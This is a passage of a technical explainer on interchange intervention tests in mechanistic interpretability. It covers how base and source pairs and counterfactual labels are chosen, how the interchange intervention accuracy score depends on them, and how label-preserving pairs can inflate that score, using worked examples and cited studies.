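# Choosing input pairs and counterfactual labels for interchange intervention tests

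## Interchange interventions and the two inputs they need

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, whose intermediate results are called activations. Anyone who has the network can read and overwrite every activation, but the numbers alone don't show what method the network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to describe such methods as short algorithms that a person can follow and that faithfully simplify what the network computes. In an interchange intervention, one of the field's main experiments, the investigator runs the network on one input, copies some of its activations into a run on a second input, and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts.

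### The algorithm and the place in the network

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a toy case. A network receives three integers x, y and z, each from 0 to 9, and outputs the correct sum for all 1,000 possible inputs. It might add x and y first and then z, add y and z first and then x, or add all three at once. These procedures have identical outputs, so no test of the outputs alone can distinguish them.

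The investigator therefore writes one of the procedures down as a causal model. A causal model is a set of variables, with a rule for computing each variable's value from the values of others. Some variables hold the input, some hold the output, and the rest are intermediate. In the toy case, the model computes S1 = x + y, copies z into a variable w, and outputs S1 + w. Because the model can be run, the investigator can also use it to work out what would happen if a variable had a different value. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), the fullest statement of the theory, defines the basic kind of intervention as replacing a variable's rule with a constant. For example, setting S1 to 9 overrides the value computed from x and y, so the model outputs 9 + w. A neural network also fits the definition of a causal model, with activations as variables and the arithmetic of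 its layers as rules, so the investigator can make a matching change in both and compare the outputs.

To make a matching change, the investigator has to specify where in the network the variable is. An alignment is the claim that a particular part of the activations carries a particular variable of the causal model. In the toy case, the hypothesis is that location L1 carries S1 and location L2 carries w. The input and output variables need no search, because the investigator already knows how the network encodes its digits and how to read its answer. For the intermediate variable under test, called the hypothesised variable, the investigator has to propose locations and try them.

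An alignment also has to specify which activations stand for which value. The theory assigns activations the value that the causal model computes on the same input, so nobody needs to decode them. For example, the activations at L1 when the network reads (4,5,6) stand for 9, because the causal model gives S1 the value 9 on that input. But two inputs might produce identical activations at L1 even though the causal model gives them different values of S1. In that case, as Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction*, the network does not implement the causal model under that alignment.

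An easier way to look for x + y at L1 is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a variable's value from the activations. In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues argue that a probe can't show whether the network uses that information, because it measures only correlation. They demonstrate this with a small network built so that the information a probe detects in it has no effect on the output. Testing whether a network uses the information requires changing the information and observing the effect on the output.

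### One swap, step by step

An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. The investigator runs the network on the base and observes the output. The source supplies the new value of the hypothesised variable. For example, a test of the claim that L1 carries S1 could use (1,2,3) as the base and (4,5,6) as the source.

1. Run the causal model on the source. It gives S1 = 4 + 5 = 9.
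2. Run the causal model on the base with S1 held at 9. The base's own z is still 3, so the output is 9 + 3 = 12. Without the intervention it would be 6. The value 12 is the counterfactual label, the output that the hypothesis predicts for this pair.
3. Run the network on the source and save the activations at L1.
4. Run the network on the base. When the computation reaches L1, overwrite the activations there with the saved ones, then let the remaining layers finish.
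5. Compare the network's output with 12.

If the output is 12, the pair counts as a success. An output of 6 is a failure and would mean that the swap had no effect on the answer. An output of 15, the source's own sum, is also a failure and would suggest that the swap had carried over the source's z along with its x and y.

An interchange intervention needs a source input because the investigator does not know how this network represents a 9. Setting S1 to 9 in the causal model takes one line of code, but doing so in the network requires the right vector of activations. The only reliable way to get that vector is to run the network on an input for which S1 is 9. The intervention can therefore set the variable only to values that some available input produces.

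One successful intervention proves little, because the full hypothesis is an equality between two functions. In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues require the equality to hold for every base and every source, which means a million ordered pairs for 1,000 inputs. The other intermediate variable needs its own check. If L2 carries w, then swapping L2 between the same two inputs should give 1 + 2 + 6 = 9. If both equalities hold for all pairs, the causal model is an abstraction of the network. This conclusion is fairly strong, since it implies that the network does not use z at L1, although the activations there might still correlate with z and probably would in a densely connected network.

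### From single pairs to a score

Trained networks rarely pass on every pair, so researchers report the share that pass. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, which Geiger and co-workers proposed in 2022. Write b for the base, s for the source, N for the network and C for the causal model. Let L be the location under test and V the hypothesised variable. Then

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{(b,s)\sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{L\leftarrow s}(b) = C_{V\leftarrow s}(b)\,\big]\Big]$$

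The left side of the inner equation is the network's output on the base after the swap at L, and the right side is the counterfactual label. The bold 1 equals one when they agree and zero otherwise, and the expectation averages this over pairs drawn from a distribution P.

The definition includes P but the theory does not specify it, so the investigator has to choose it, and the choice can determine the result. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues require only that P be a probability distribution over the interventions that the alignment allows. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) averages uniformly over every combination of inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) defines the score over a finite set of pairs, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) defines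 it over pairs that combine a collection of base prompts with a collection of source prompts.

In the extreme case, P always uses the same input as both base and source. *Causal Abstraction* points out that IIA then reduces to ordinary task accuracy. The swap replaces activations with themselves, so a network that adds correctly scores 100% at any location, including one that has nothing to do with x + y.

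A small network from the 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues also shows this dependence, with pairs that look reasonable. The task is logical "and". The inputs p and q are each true or false, and the output is true only if both are true. The causal model stores p in one variable and q in another, then combines them. The network codes true as 1 and false as 0 and has two hidden neurons, H1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and H2 = 0.34p + 0.94q. It outputs "true" when H1 + H2 exceeds 1.8, which is correct on all four inputs. Suppose the alignment places p at H1.

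That alignment is wrong, since H1 mixes p with q. With (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source, the causal model predicts "true", but the network adds the source's H1 (0.60) to the base's H2 (0.94), gets 1.54, and answers "false". The paper uses a mismatch of this kind to reject the alignment. However, checking all sixteen ordered pairs of inputs by hand shows that only this one fails. The table gives the IIA of this same alignment under different choices of P.

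| Pairs drawn (uniformly) | Pairs that pass | IIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only bases in which q is false | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| All ordered pairs | 15 of 16 | 94% |
| Base (false, true), sources in which p is true | 1 of 2 | 50% |

The network, the causal model and the alignment are the same in every row, so an IIA reported without a description of its pairs is not really a finding about a network.

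### Learning which part to swap

In this example the fault lies in taking single neurons as the unit. Plot H1 and H2 as the two coordinates of a point and turn the axes by 20 degrees: the new coordinates are exactly p and q, and swapping the first of them gives the right answer on all sixteen pairs. The same idea works in larger networks. A layer with d activations is a point in a d-dimensional space, and a variable may lie along some set of directions in that space, a subspace, that matches no particular neurons. Muratore and Mathis write the swap as

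$$h_{b\leftarrow s} = \pi h_s + (I-\pi)h_b$$

where h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and on the source, and π is the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector inside the chosen subspace. The base keeps everything outside it.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method in Geiger and colleagues' 2023 paper, finds the subspace by training. The investigator picks a layer and a number of dimensions, freezes the network and the causal model, and trains only a rotation of the layer's axes. Each training example consists of a base, a source and the counterfactual label. The program rotates the activations of both inputs, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotates back, runs the rest of the network, and measures how far the output is from the label. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to reduce that distance. After training, the investigator computes IIA on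 further examples of the same form. For one task in the paper, judging whether two pairs of objects are alike in being equal or unequal, there were 640,000 training examples and 19,200 test examples.

DAS therefore uses the same kind of data to find a subspace and to test it, so a flaw in the data can affect both steps. If a wrong subspace can score well on the training pairs, the search will tend to find one, and it will then also score well on test pairs drawn in the same way.

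### Where the method came from, and what it leaves open

The method began in the study of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced the interchange intervention in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They used it to test whether BERT, a language model then in wide use, stored the relation between two words (for example, that every pug is a dog) before computing the effect of a "not" in the sentence. They ran about seven million interventions at a single location, one for every pair of examples in their dataset, and conceded that the procedure had no formal grounding yet. The 2021 paper supplied that grounding from the theory of causal abstraction and applied the method to sentences with several quantifiers and negations. Because the number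 of runs grows with the square of the number of inputs, the paper sampled 1,000 sentence pairs and ran all one million combinations at each location. It also kept only examples that the network had labelled correctly, which was itself a decision about P.

Most users of the method take these decisions from a benchmark. RAVEL tests facts about entities, such as the continent a place is on, and MIB's tasks include multiple-choice questions and two-digit addition. Both rank methods by how often the output after the swap matches the counterfactual label, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026). *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that MIB also fixes in advance which second input goes with each original input, so that results are comparable. But any weakness in the pairs then affects every entry in the ranking.

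Muratore and Mathis observe that IIA depends only on the causal model's outputs under intervention, so different variables and rules that yield the same outputs would give the same result. The test therefore depends on a list of input pairs and the expected output for each, both of which the investigator must choose.

The first choice is which input pairs to draw. Even the textbook pair above can't distinguish an L1 that carries x + y from one that carries y + z. If L1 carried y + z, the swap would bring over 5 + 6 = 11, the network would add the base's x, which is 1, and the output would again be 12.

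The second decision is what output to expect. Researchers usually run the causal model and use its answer. Muratore and Mathis instead take the expected answers from the frozen network, including on questions it gets wrong, so a mistake it makes about the source should carry over to the base.

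## How the causal model supplies the counterfactual label

As in the addition example, the investigator computes a counterfactual label by running the causal model twice. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, write this with a function, GetVals, that runs a model on an input and returns the value of a chosen variable. For a causal model C, hypothesised variable V, base b and source s, the label is

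$$C_{V\leftarrow s}(b)=\mathrm{GetVals}\big(C_{V\leftarrow v},\,b,\,\mathrm{Out}\big)\quad\text{where}\quad v=\mathrm{GetVals}(C,\,s,\,V)$$

The investigator runs the causal model twice, first on the source to get v, the value of V, and then on the base with V fixed at v. In the second run, the model recomputes everything that depends on V, and everything else keeps its value on the base. The investigator then reads the label from the output variable, Out. Exchanging the base and the source gives a different test, often with a different label.

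Counterfactual labels contain information that the correct answers to ordinary inputs do not. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network for logical "and" that answers all four possible inputs correctly but matches the counterfactual label on only 26 of 32 swaps. After they train the network on one labelled pair for a single update, it matches the label on all 32 swaps and still answers all four inputs correctly.

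### A price and a bracket

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) study how Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, answers a question about prices. The prompt contains a lower bound, an upper bound and a dollar amount, and Alpaca must answer "Yes" only if the amount lies between the bounds and "No" otherwise. One of their causal models, Left Boundary, has a single intermediate variable, which is true when the amount is higher than the lower bound. The output step gives "Yes" only if this variable is true and the amount is lower than the upper bound.

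In the example, the base prompt has the bracket 2.50 to 7.50 and the amount 1.50. The source prompt has the bracket 3.50 to 8.50 and the amount 9.50. The correct answer to both prompts is "No", because the base amount is below its bracket and the source amount is above its bracket.

1. Run the causal model on the source. Since 9.50 is higher than 3.50, the variable is true.
2. Run the causal model on the base with the variable held at true. The base's own comparison, 1.50 against 2.50, would have made it false.
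3. Recompute the output. The variable is true and 1.50 is lower than 7.50, so the output is "Yes".

The label is "Yes" even though that is the wrong answer to both prompts. A network fails on this pair if the swap doesn't change its output or if it repeats the source's answer. The intervention puts the causal model in a state that no ordinary prompt with these numbers could produce, since 1.50 is not higher than 2.50. If the base and source prompts trade roles, the variable's new value is false and the label is "No".

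Arithmetic has similar cases. If the hypothesised variable is the carry from the units column, the base is 47 + 28, and the source is a sum with no carry, then the label is 65. The correct sum is 75, but the causal model outputs 65 when the carry is set to 0.

### One pair, several labels

Left Boundary is one of four causal models that Wu and colleagues wrote for the price task. All four give the correct answer to every prompt. Working the same base and source through each of them by hand gives these labels:

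| Causal model | Hypothesised variable | Value on the source | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left Boundary | Is the amount above the lower bound? | True | Yes |
| Left and Right Boundary | Is the amount below the upper bound? | False | No |
| Mid-point Distance | The middle of the bracket | 6.00 | No |
| Bracket Identity | The bracket itself | 3.50 to 8.50 | No |

The Left and Right Boundary model also has the variable from the first row, and swapping it gives "Yes" again. Under Mid-point Distance, the output is "Yes" if the amount is no further from the bracket's mid-point than half the bracket's width. Swapping in the source's mid-point gives "No", because the base's amount of 1.50 is 4.50 away from that mid-point and half the width of the base's bracket is 2.50.

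The two prompts therefore have no counterfactual label until the investigator states a causal model and a variable. Wu and colleagues generated a separate set of labelled pairs for each causal model. Their best IIA across the locations they searched was 0.90 for Left Boundary and 0.86 for Left and Right Boundary, compared with 0.70 for Mid-point Distance and 0.72 for Bracket Identity. Alpaca's 85% accuracy on ordinary prompts couldn't distinguish the four causal models, because they all give the same answers to those prompts.

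Different hypotheses sometimes give the same label. In the addition example, the base (1,2,3) and the source (4,5,6) gave 12 whether the network added x and y first or y and z first. If the source is (4,5,7) instead, the labels are 12 and 13, so the network's output can distinguish between the hypotheses. In general, for a base (x, y, z) and a source (x′, y′, z′), swapping in the source's partial sum gives the label x′ + y′ + z under the first hypothesis and x + y′ + z′ under the second.

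The condition for a tie follows from setting the two labels equal. The term y′ is on both sides and cancels, so

$$x'+y'+z=x+y'+z'\iff x'-x=z'-z$$

The labels tie when the first and last digits change by the same amount between base and source. In the pair (1,2,3) and (4,5,6), both go up by 3. If all the digits come from independent uniform draws, a change of d occurs in 10 − |d| of the 100 combinations of old and new digit. The chance that the two changes are equal is therefore

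$$\sum_{d=-9}^{9}\left(\frac{10-|d|}{100}\right)^2=\frac{670}{10{,}000}=6.7\%$$

So random drawing produces few ties between these two hypotheses. Writing pairs by hand can produce many more, because any two runs of consecutive digits tie.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran a test of this kind on a trained language model. They trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, and wrote seven causal models, each of which stores a different part of the sum in its one intermediate variable. The labels for the two pairs above, with (1,2,3) as the base, are:

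| Stored in the variable | Label, source (4,5,6) | Label, source (4,5,7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| y | 9 | 9 |
| z | 9 | 10 |
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 13 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 16 |

The first source input gives only three different labels for seven hypotheses. The second gives five, but y + z and x + z still get the same label.

Over many pairs, the model that stores x + y had a higher IIA than the models that store y + z or x + z. Pîslar and colleagues think this is because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it has seen x but not z when it processes y. The model that stores the whole sum had a perfect IIA at every layer, but they call it trivial. Its label is always the source's own answer, so it passes whenever the swap carries over everything that affects the output. They also point out that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, since one can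 always add useless steps. An investigator can only compute labels for algorithms that somebody has written down.

### Variables that matter only for some questions

Sometimes the variable does not affect the answer to the base prompt, so the label is the base's original answer. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around such cases. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes, and the aim is to change one attribute inside the network without disturbing the others. For example, suppose the hypothesised variable is a city's continent and the source is "Tokyo is a large city". The label for the base "Paris is in the continent of" is "Asia", but the label for "People in Paris speak" is still "French" because the answer does not depend on the continent variable.

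No extra step is needed to get the second label. A causal model for this task stores each attribute of the city in its own variable, and the question determines which one the output step uses. After the swap, the continent is Asia in both cases, but the output step never looks at it when the question is about language. In Huang and colleagues' notation, E is the base's entity, E′ the source's entity, A the attribute that the base asks about and A\* the attribute under intervention. The label is then

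$$y=\begin{cases}A_{E'} & \text{if } A^*=A\\ A_{E} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The benchmark scores the two kinds of pair separately. The Cause score is the share of correct outputs when the base input is about the swapped attribute, and the Iso score (for "isolate") is the share when it is about a different attribute. The main score is the average of the two.

An investigator who left out the pairs with unchanged labels would miss a serious fault, in which the intervention also changes attributes it should leave alone. Replacing everything the network has stored about Paris with what it has stored about Tokyo would produce "Asia", as predicted, but it would also change the answer about language to "Japanese". Leaving these pairs out of training can cause the same fault. Huang and colleagues first trained DAS on Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta, using only pairs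 whose base prompt asked about the swapped attribute. The subspace it found for the continent also changed the answer to questions about time zones 62% of the time. Training on both kinds of pairs raised the main score, averaged over all five types of entity, from 56.5% to 60.1% on entities absent from training and from 57.3% to 65.6% on new wordings of the prompts.

A label that predicts no change in the output can still be wrong about the network. Suppose the hypothesised variable is the country, the source is about Tokyo, and the base asks which continent Paris is in. RAVEL's rule gives the label "Europe", because the question is not about the country. But a city's country determines its continent, as Huang and colleagues note, so a network might store only the country and work out the continent from it when asked. The causal model for that network gives the label "Asia", even though it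 gives the same answers as RAVEL's model without an intervention.

Huang and colleagues found some attributes that none of the five methods that learn from labels could separate. Changing a city's country also affected the answer about its language, and latitude and longitude affected each other. Huang and colleagues treat such failures as possible evidence about how the network organises its knowledge, and they do not assume that a perfect score is possible. This seems right to me, because a mismatch on such a pair may come from a badly chosen subspace or from a causal model that separates two things the network keeps together.

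Relevance can also depend on another variable in the same input. In one task that Geiger and colleagues use, the input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit acts as a pointer. A pointer from 0 to 3 selects the top-right digit as the answer, one from 4 to 6 selects the bottom-left, and one from 7 to 9 selects the bottom-right. If the base has a pointer of 5, with 2 at the top right, 7 at the bottom left and 1 at the bottom right, its answer is 7. Swapping in a bottom-left digit of 4 changes the label to 4. If the base's pointer were 8, the answer would be 1 both before and after the same swap. If the hypothesised variable is the pointer, a source with a pointer of 8 changes the original base's label from 7 to 1, whatever the source's other digits are.

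### Labels without an algorithm

In all these examples the investigator writes an algorithm and runs it. Muratore and Mathis argue that the test doesn't require this. They conclude that, since IIA depends only on the causal model's outputs, the investigator can specify the expected outputs directly by listing the possible answers, one for each value of the variable, and giving a rule for which answer a swap should produce.

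In their main example, the base input is a multiple-choice question about the colour of coconuts. Its options are lettered X, C, P and A, and brown is second, so the correct answer is C. The hypothesised variable is the position of the correct option. The source input is another question, with options lettered K, B, Q and D, and its correct option is fourth. After the source's position is swapped into the base, the expected output is A, the base's fourth letter, not the source's D. For questions like those in RAVEL, they add a condition to the rule. If the base asks about the swapped attribute, the expected output is the source's value for that attribute. Otherwise, it is the base's original answer.

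Without the algorithm, the experimenter still needs the variable's value on the source input. One option is to take it from an answer key. Muratore and Mathis instead run the network on the source and record how it divides its probability among the listed answers. The two methods give different labels when the network is wrong about the source.

### When the network gets the source wrong

A causal model that solves a task perfectly gives the labels that a perfect network would match. Suppose the second option is correct in the source input, but the network picks the third. If the investigator has found the right location, the activations there represent "third", and swapping them into the base run should change the network's answer to the base's third option. But the causal model's label is the base's second option, because it is based on the correct answer to the source. The swap then counts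 as a failure even though the investigator identified the location correctly.

In their study of Alpaca, Wu and colleagues note that IIA can reach 100% for an imperfect network if the causal model reproduces the network's errors, but their own causal models never make errors. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, the best IIA for Left and Right Boundary was 0.71, compared with 0.88 on prompts it answered correctly. They suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism in both cases and narrowly misses the right output. That may be so, but the task has only two answers, and with labels from an ideal algorithm we can't tell whether a swap failed because the alignment is wrong or because the alignment is right and the swap reproduced the network's own mistake. Many studies avoid this problem by keeping only inputs that the network answers correctly.

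Muratore and Mathis tested the choice of label directly on ARC (Easy), a set of grade-school science questions with four options each. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes ARC (Easy) among its more realistic tasks. No short algorithm can answer such questions, so gold labels require an answer key. Muratore and Mathis used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They fixed one layer and one token position, and trained a 16-dimensional subspace there on 2,241 questions, including those the network got wrong. The network answered 79.7% of these questions correctly, so its own answer differed from the gold label for about one source in five.

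They compared four training labels. The first was the network's full probability distribution over the source's four options. The second kept only the top option's probability and spread the rest evenly over the other three. The third put all the probability on the network's top option, and the fourth put it all on the correct option. They then tested on 589 pairs made from other questions, checking whether the network's answer to the base after the swap matched its original answer to the source. In 111 of these pairs, the network had answered the source wrongly.

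| Training label | Agreement, all pairs | Agreement, source answered wrongly | KL | Benchmark's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network's full distribution | 94.8% | 85.9% | 0.020 | 70.03 |
| Top option with its probability | 95.2% | 84.7% | 0.028 | 69.95 |
| Network's top option only | 92.9% | 79.3% | 0.117 | 68.27 |
| Correct option (gold) | 92.4% | 72.1% | 0.090 | 71.45 |
| No swap | 25.6% | 30.6% | 1.548 | not reported |

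The KL column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With p as the network's distribution on the source and q as its distribution on the base after the swap, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

When the network answered the source input incorrectly, the full distribution beat gold labels by almost 14 points. Muratore and Mathis attribute this gap to the gold label describing the task rather than the state of the network, which is what a swap tests. But only the full distribution also records how confident the network was. The network was often unsure, giving its top option an average probability of 0.78 even on questions it answered correctly.

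Comparing the network's top option with the correct option removes that second difference, because both labels put all the probability on one answer. Agreement is then 79.3% for the top option and 72.1% for the correct option, a gap of about eight of the 111 pairs. The standard deviations over three training runs were 3.9 and 5.6 points, so this difference is suggestive at best. Restoring the network's probability for its top option raised agreement to 84.7%, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from keeping the network's confidence.

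The KL figures support the same reading. Gold labels did better than the network's top option on this measure, at 0.090 against 0.117. Overconfidence accounts for part of both figures. Muratore and Mathis corrected for it by rescaling the outputs with a single fitted number, which lowered the figures to 0.058 and 0.063, still about three times the 0.019 for the full distribution.

Gold labels scored highest on the benchmark's own score, at 71.45 against 70.03 for the full distribution. Muratore and Mathis expected this because the score rewards the correct answer. The lead is small, about the size of the standard deviations (1.36 and 1.21 points). The score also covers only questions that the network answers correctly, where its top option is the correct one, so the score can't show which label is better when the two options differ.

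Each kind of label thus did best on the measure closest to it, and which measure to use depends on the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that a location carries the position the network has selected, the network's own answer is the right standard. The hypothesis that the location carries the correct position is stronger, and every source input that the network answers wrongly is evidence against it.

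Muratore and Mathis repeated the comparison on simple colour questions, again without removing wrong answers. Gold labels had the lowest agreement with the network's answers on both networks they tried. For Gemma, agreement was 82.2% with the full distribution, 79.6% with the top option and 78.2% with gold labels. For Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a smaller model from Alibaba, it was 82.4%, 82.9% and 79.8%, respectively.

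Taking labels from the network has its own drawbacks. The source may contain no question about the variable. For "Tokyo is a large city", for example, Muratore and Mathis have to ask the network about the continent in a separate prompt. The labels are also only as accurate as the network's distribution over the listed answers. On RAVEL the list mixed countries, continents and languages, and for continent the network's top entry was correct on only 43.8% of prompts. Their method scored below DAS with gold labels for every network and attribute they tested on RAVEL.

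They also concede that their tasks had short, obvious lists of answers, and that a more abstract variable might not have one. For the carry in 47 + 28, the possible answers are 75 and 65, and listing them already requires solving the sum. A high IIA with such labels also does not prove that the subspace is the right one. More than one subspace may produce the expected answers, and a swap can change the output through a pathway unrelated to the hypothesised variable.

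## How label-preserving and uninformative pairs raise the score

Even with a correct label on every pair, an intervention that does nothing can have a high IIA. Suppose the investigator swaps activations at a location that has no influence on the answer. The network then gives its usual answer to the base, and the pair counts as a success if the counterfactual label equals that answer. On some tasks the label equals that answer for 98% of randomly drawn pairs.

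### Three questions about each pair

An investigator can sort the pairs before running the network, since the sorting needs only the causal model. Three questions are enough:

1. Does the hypothesised variable have a different value on the source than on the base?
2. Does the counterfactual label differ from the base's own label, meaning the correct answer to the base without any swap? If it does, the pair is label-changing. If not, it is label-preserving.
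3. Does the counterfactual label differ from the source's own label? If it does, this is an anti-copy pair, because an intervention that copies the source's answer gets it wrong.

The label can change only if the variable's value changes, because setting a variable to the value it already has doesn't affect the causal model. But changing the value doesn't always change the label. For example, if a swap changes Paris's continent from Europe to Asia, the answer to a question about the language spoken there is still "French".

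Mueller and colleagues note that some of the second inputs in MIB have the same correct answer as the original input and others have a different one. But comparing the correct answers does not settle the second question, because the counterfactual label also depends on the hypothesised variable. In the price example, the correct answer to both prompts was "No", but the label was "Yes".

Logical "and" is small enough to list in full. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The output is X AND Y, the hypothesised variable is X, and the label is therefore the source's X AND the base's Y. If all four bits are independent and each is 1 half of the time, the 16 combinations of base and source are equally likely. They fall into six kinds:

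| X changes? | Label differs from base's? | Label differs from source's? | Cases | A failure that such pairs can expose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | No | 6 | The swap damages the network |
| No | No | Yes | 2 | The swap copies the source's answer |
| Yes | No | No | 3 | The swap ignores the base's Y |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 | The swap copies the source's answer |
| Yes | Yes | No | 3 | The swap does nothing |
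| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | The swap does nothing, or copies the source's answer |

The most common kind of pair, shown in the top row, is also the least useful. Four of its six cases use the same input as base and source, so the swap leaves the activations unchanged. Only one case in 16 can expose both of the simplest failures.

### What wrong interventions score

The next table lists all 16 cases, with inputs written as (X, Y). The last three columns show the outputs of three wrong interventions, with outputs that differ from the label in bold.

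| Base | Source | Label | Do nothing | Copy the source's answer | Swap Y instead of X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0) | (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0) | (0,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0) | (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0) | (1,1) | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| (0,1) | (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | (0,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | (1,0) | 1 | **0** | **0** | **0** |
| (0,1) | (1,1) | 1 | **0** | 1 | **0** |
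| (1,0) | (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | (0,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| (1,0) | (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | (1,1) | 0 | 0 | **1** | **1** |
| (1,1) | (0,0) | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | (0,1) | 0 | **1** | 0 | **1** |
| (1,1) | (1,0) | 1 | 1 | **0** | **0** |
| (1,1) | (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Making no intervention matches the label in 12 of 16 cases, or 75%. Copying the source's answer also scores 75%. So does always answering 0, because only four of the labels are 1. Swapping Y, the wrong variable, instead of X scores 62.5%.

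A swap does nothing if the network doesn't use the location. It makes the network give the source's answer if the location carries everything that determines the output, as the last layers of a language model tend to. A swap can also push the network towards one answer whatever the inputs are. Wu and colleagues found subspaces that do this when they searched a network with Alpaca's architecture and random weights.

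In each case the score is the share of pairs on which the wrong explanation and the hypothesis predict the same output. Such a pair is uninformative about that explanation, because either result would support or undermine both equally. The same pair can still rule out a different wrong explanation. For example, base (1,1) with source (0,1) doesn't distinguish the hypothesis from copying, but it rules out doing nothing.

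In some experiments, no pair can expose copying because the label is always the source's own answer, as it was for the addition model that stores the whole sum. *Whose Effect Is It?* studies tasks of this type, where the label is the next word the network should give for the source. It points out that swapping the network's whole state then scores exactly the network's accuracy on the sources. In 317 of its cases, both the whole-state swap and the learned direction got every test pair right, so accuracy could not distinguish them.

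### Why label-changing pairs alone are not enough

One remedy is to drop the label-preserving pairs. In the "and" example, this leaves four pairs: base (0,1) with sources (1,0) and (1,1), and base (1,1) with sources (0,0) and (0,1). The table gives each intervention's score with and without the label-preserving pairs, and adds two more wrong interventions. One writes the source's X directly into the output, regardless of the base's Y. The other reverses the base's answer, whatever the source is.

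| Intervention | All 16 pairs | 4 label-changing pairs | 12 label-preserving pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| Copy the source's answer | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Always answer 0 | 75% | 50% | 83% |
| Swap Y instead of X | 62.5% | 25% | 75% |
| Output the source's X | 75% | 100% | 67% |
| Reverse the base's answer | 25% | 100% | 0% |

Doing nothing now scores zero, as intended, but copying still scores 75%, and the two additional interventions score 100%. Outputting the source's X succeeds because the base's Y is 1 in all four pairs, so the label equals the source's X. Reversing the answer succeeds without using the source on every label-changing pair in any task with only two answers, because the label is always the opposite of the base's answer.

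Something close to this happened in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026), which studied how two language models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, judge a claim against an assumption. The claim "John visited PlaceA" is false given the assumption "John did not visit PlaceA", but undetermined given an assumption about PlaceB. One hypothesised variable records whether the assumption and the claim agree, meaning that both affirm or both deny their event. Doan and colleagues used DAS to find a subspace for this variable and swapped its value into base inputs whose two sentences described the same event.

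The swap worked well when the source's two sentences also described a single event. It reversed the answer in at least 99.6% of the pairs where it should have, and kept the answer in 85.5% to 98.4% of the pairs where it should have. When the source's sentences described different events, the swap still reversed the answer in at least 99.6% of the pairs where it should have. But it kept the answer in only 0.1% to 13.5% of the pairs where the variable had the same value on base and source, so it changed the output almost regardless of the value it was supposed to carry.

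Label-changing pairs alone would have given this subspace a nearly perfect score. The label-preserving pairs showed that the subspace doesn't carry the variable in the same form for both kinds of source. Doan and colleagues add that the training pairs did not include the condition this subspace failed, so another subspace might still pass it.

### Outputs that show which failure occurred

With only two answers, different failures often produce the same wrong output. For example, on base (0,1) with source (1,0), an output of 0 could result from the swap doing nothing, copying the source or moving Y. If a task has more possible answers, a pair can be chosen so that each failure produces a different output.

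Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, built their pairs this way. They gave language models a few solved examples followed by a new case to classify. The examples used "true" and "false" as answers in the source prompt, and "cat" and "dog" in the base prompt. They hypothesized that the model first infers the answer in a form independent of these words, then expresses it in the words the prompt uses. They chose pairs on which the model answered "true" to the source and "dog" to the base. If the hypothesis is right, a swap at the right layer should produce "cat", which is neither input's answer.

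The researchers moved the swap through the layers of Gemma-7B, an open model from Google. Up to layer 17, the output was mostly "dog", so the swap had little effect. At layers 18 to 20, the expected word appeared at least 70% of the time in nearly all settings. From layer 21, the source's output, "true", gradually replaced it, which suggests that the network had already turned its answer into a word. A single accuracy score per layer would have been low in the early and late layers without showing why.

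Tao and colleagues made every pair label-changing so that any effect of the swap would be visible. But an intervention that merely switched the base's answer to the other available word would also produce "cat". Adding sources to which the network answered "false" would check for this, because the base's "dog" should then stay "dog". The result of Doan and colleagues suggests that this check is worth making, even though a swap that reverses answers indiscriminately may seem far-fetched.

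### A small panel for the "and" task

For logical "and", three pairs are enough to defeat every wrong intervention listed so far:

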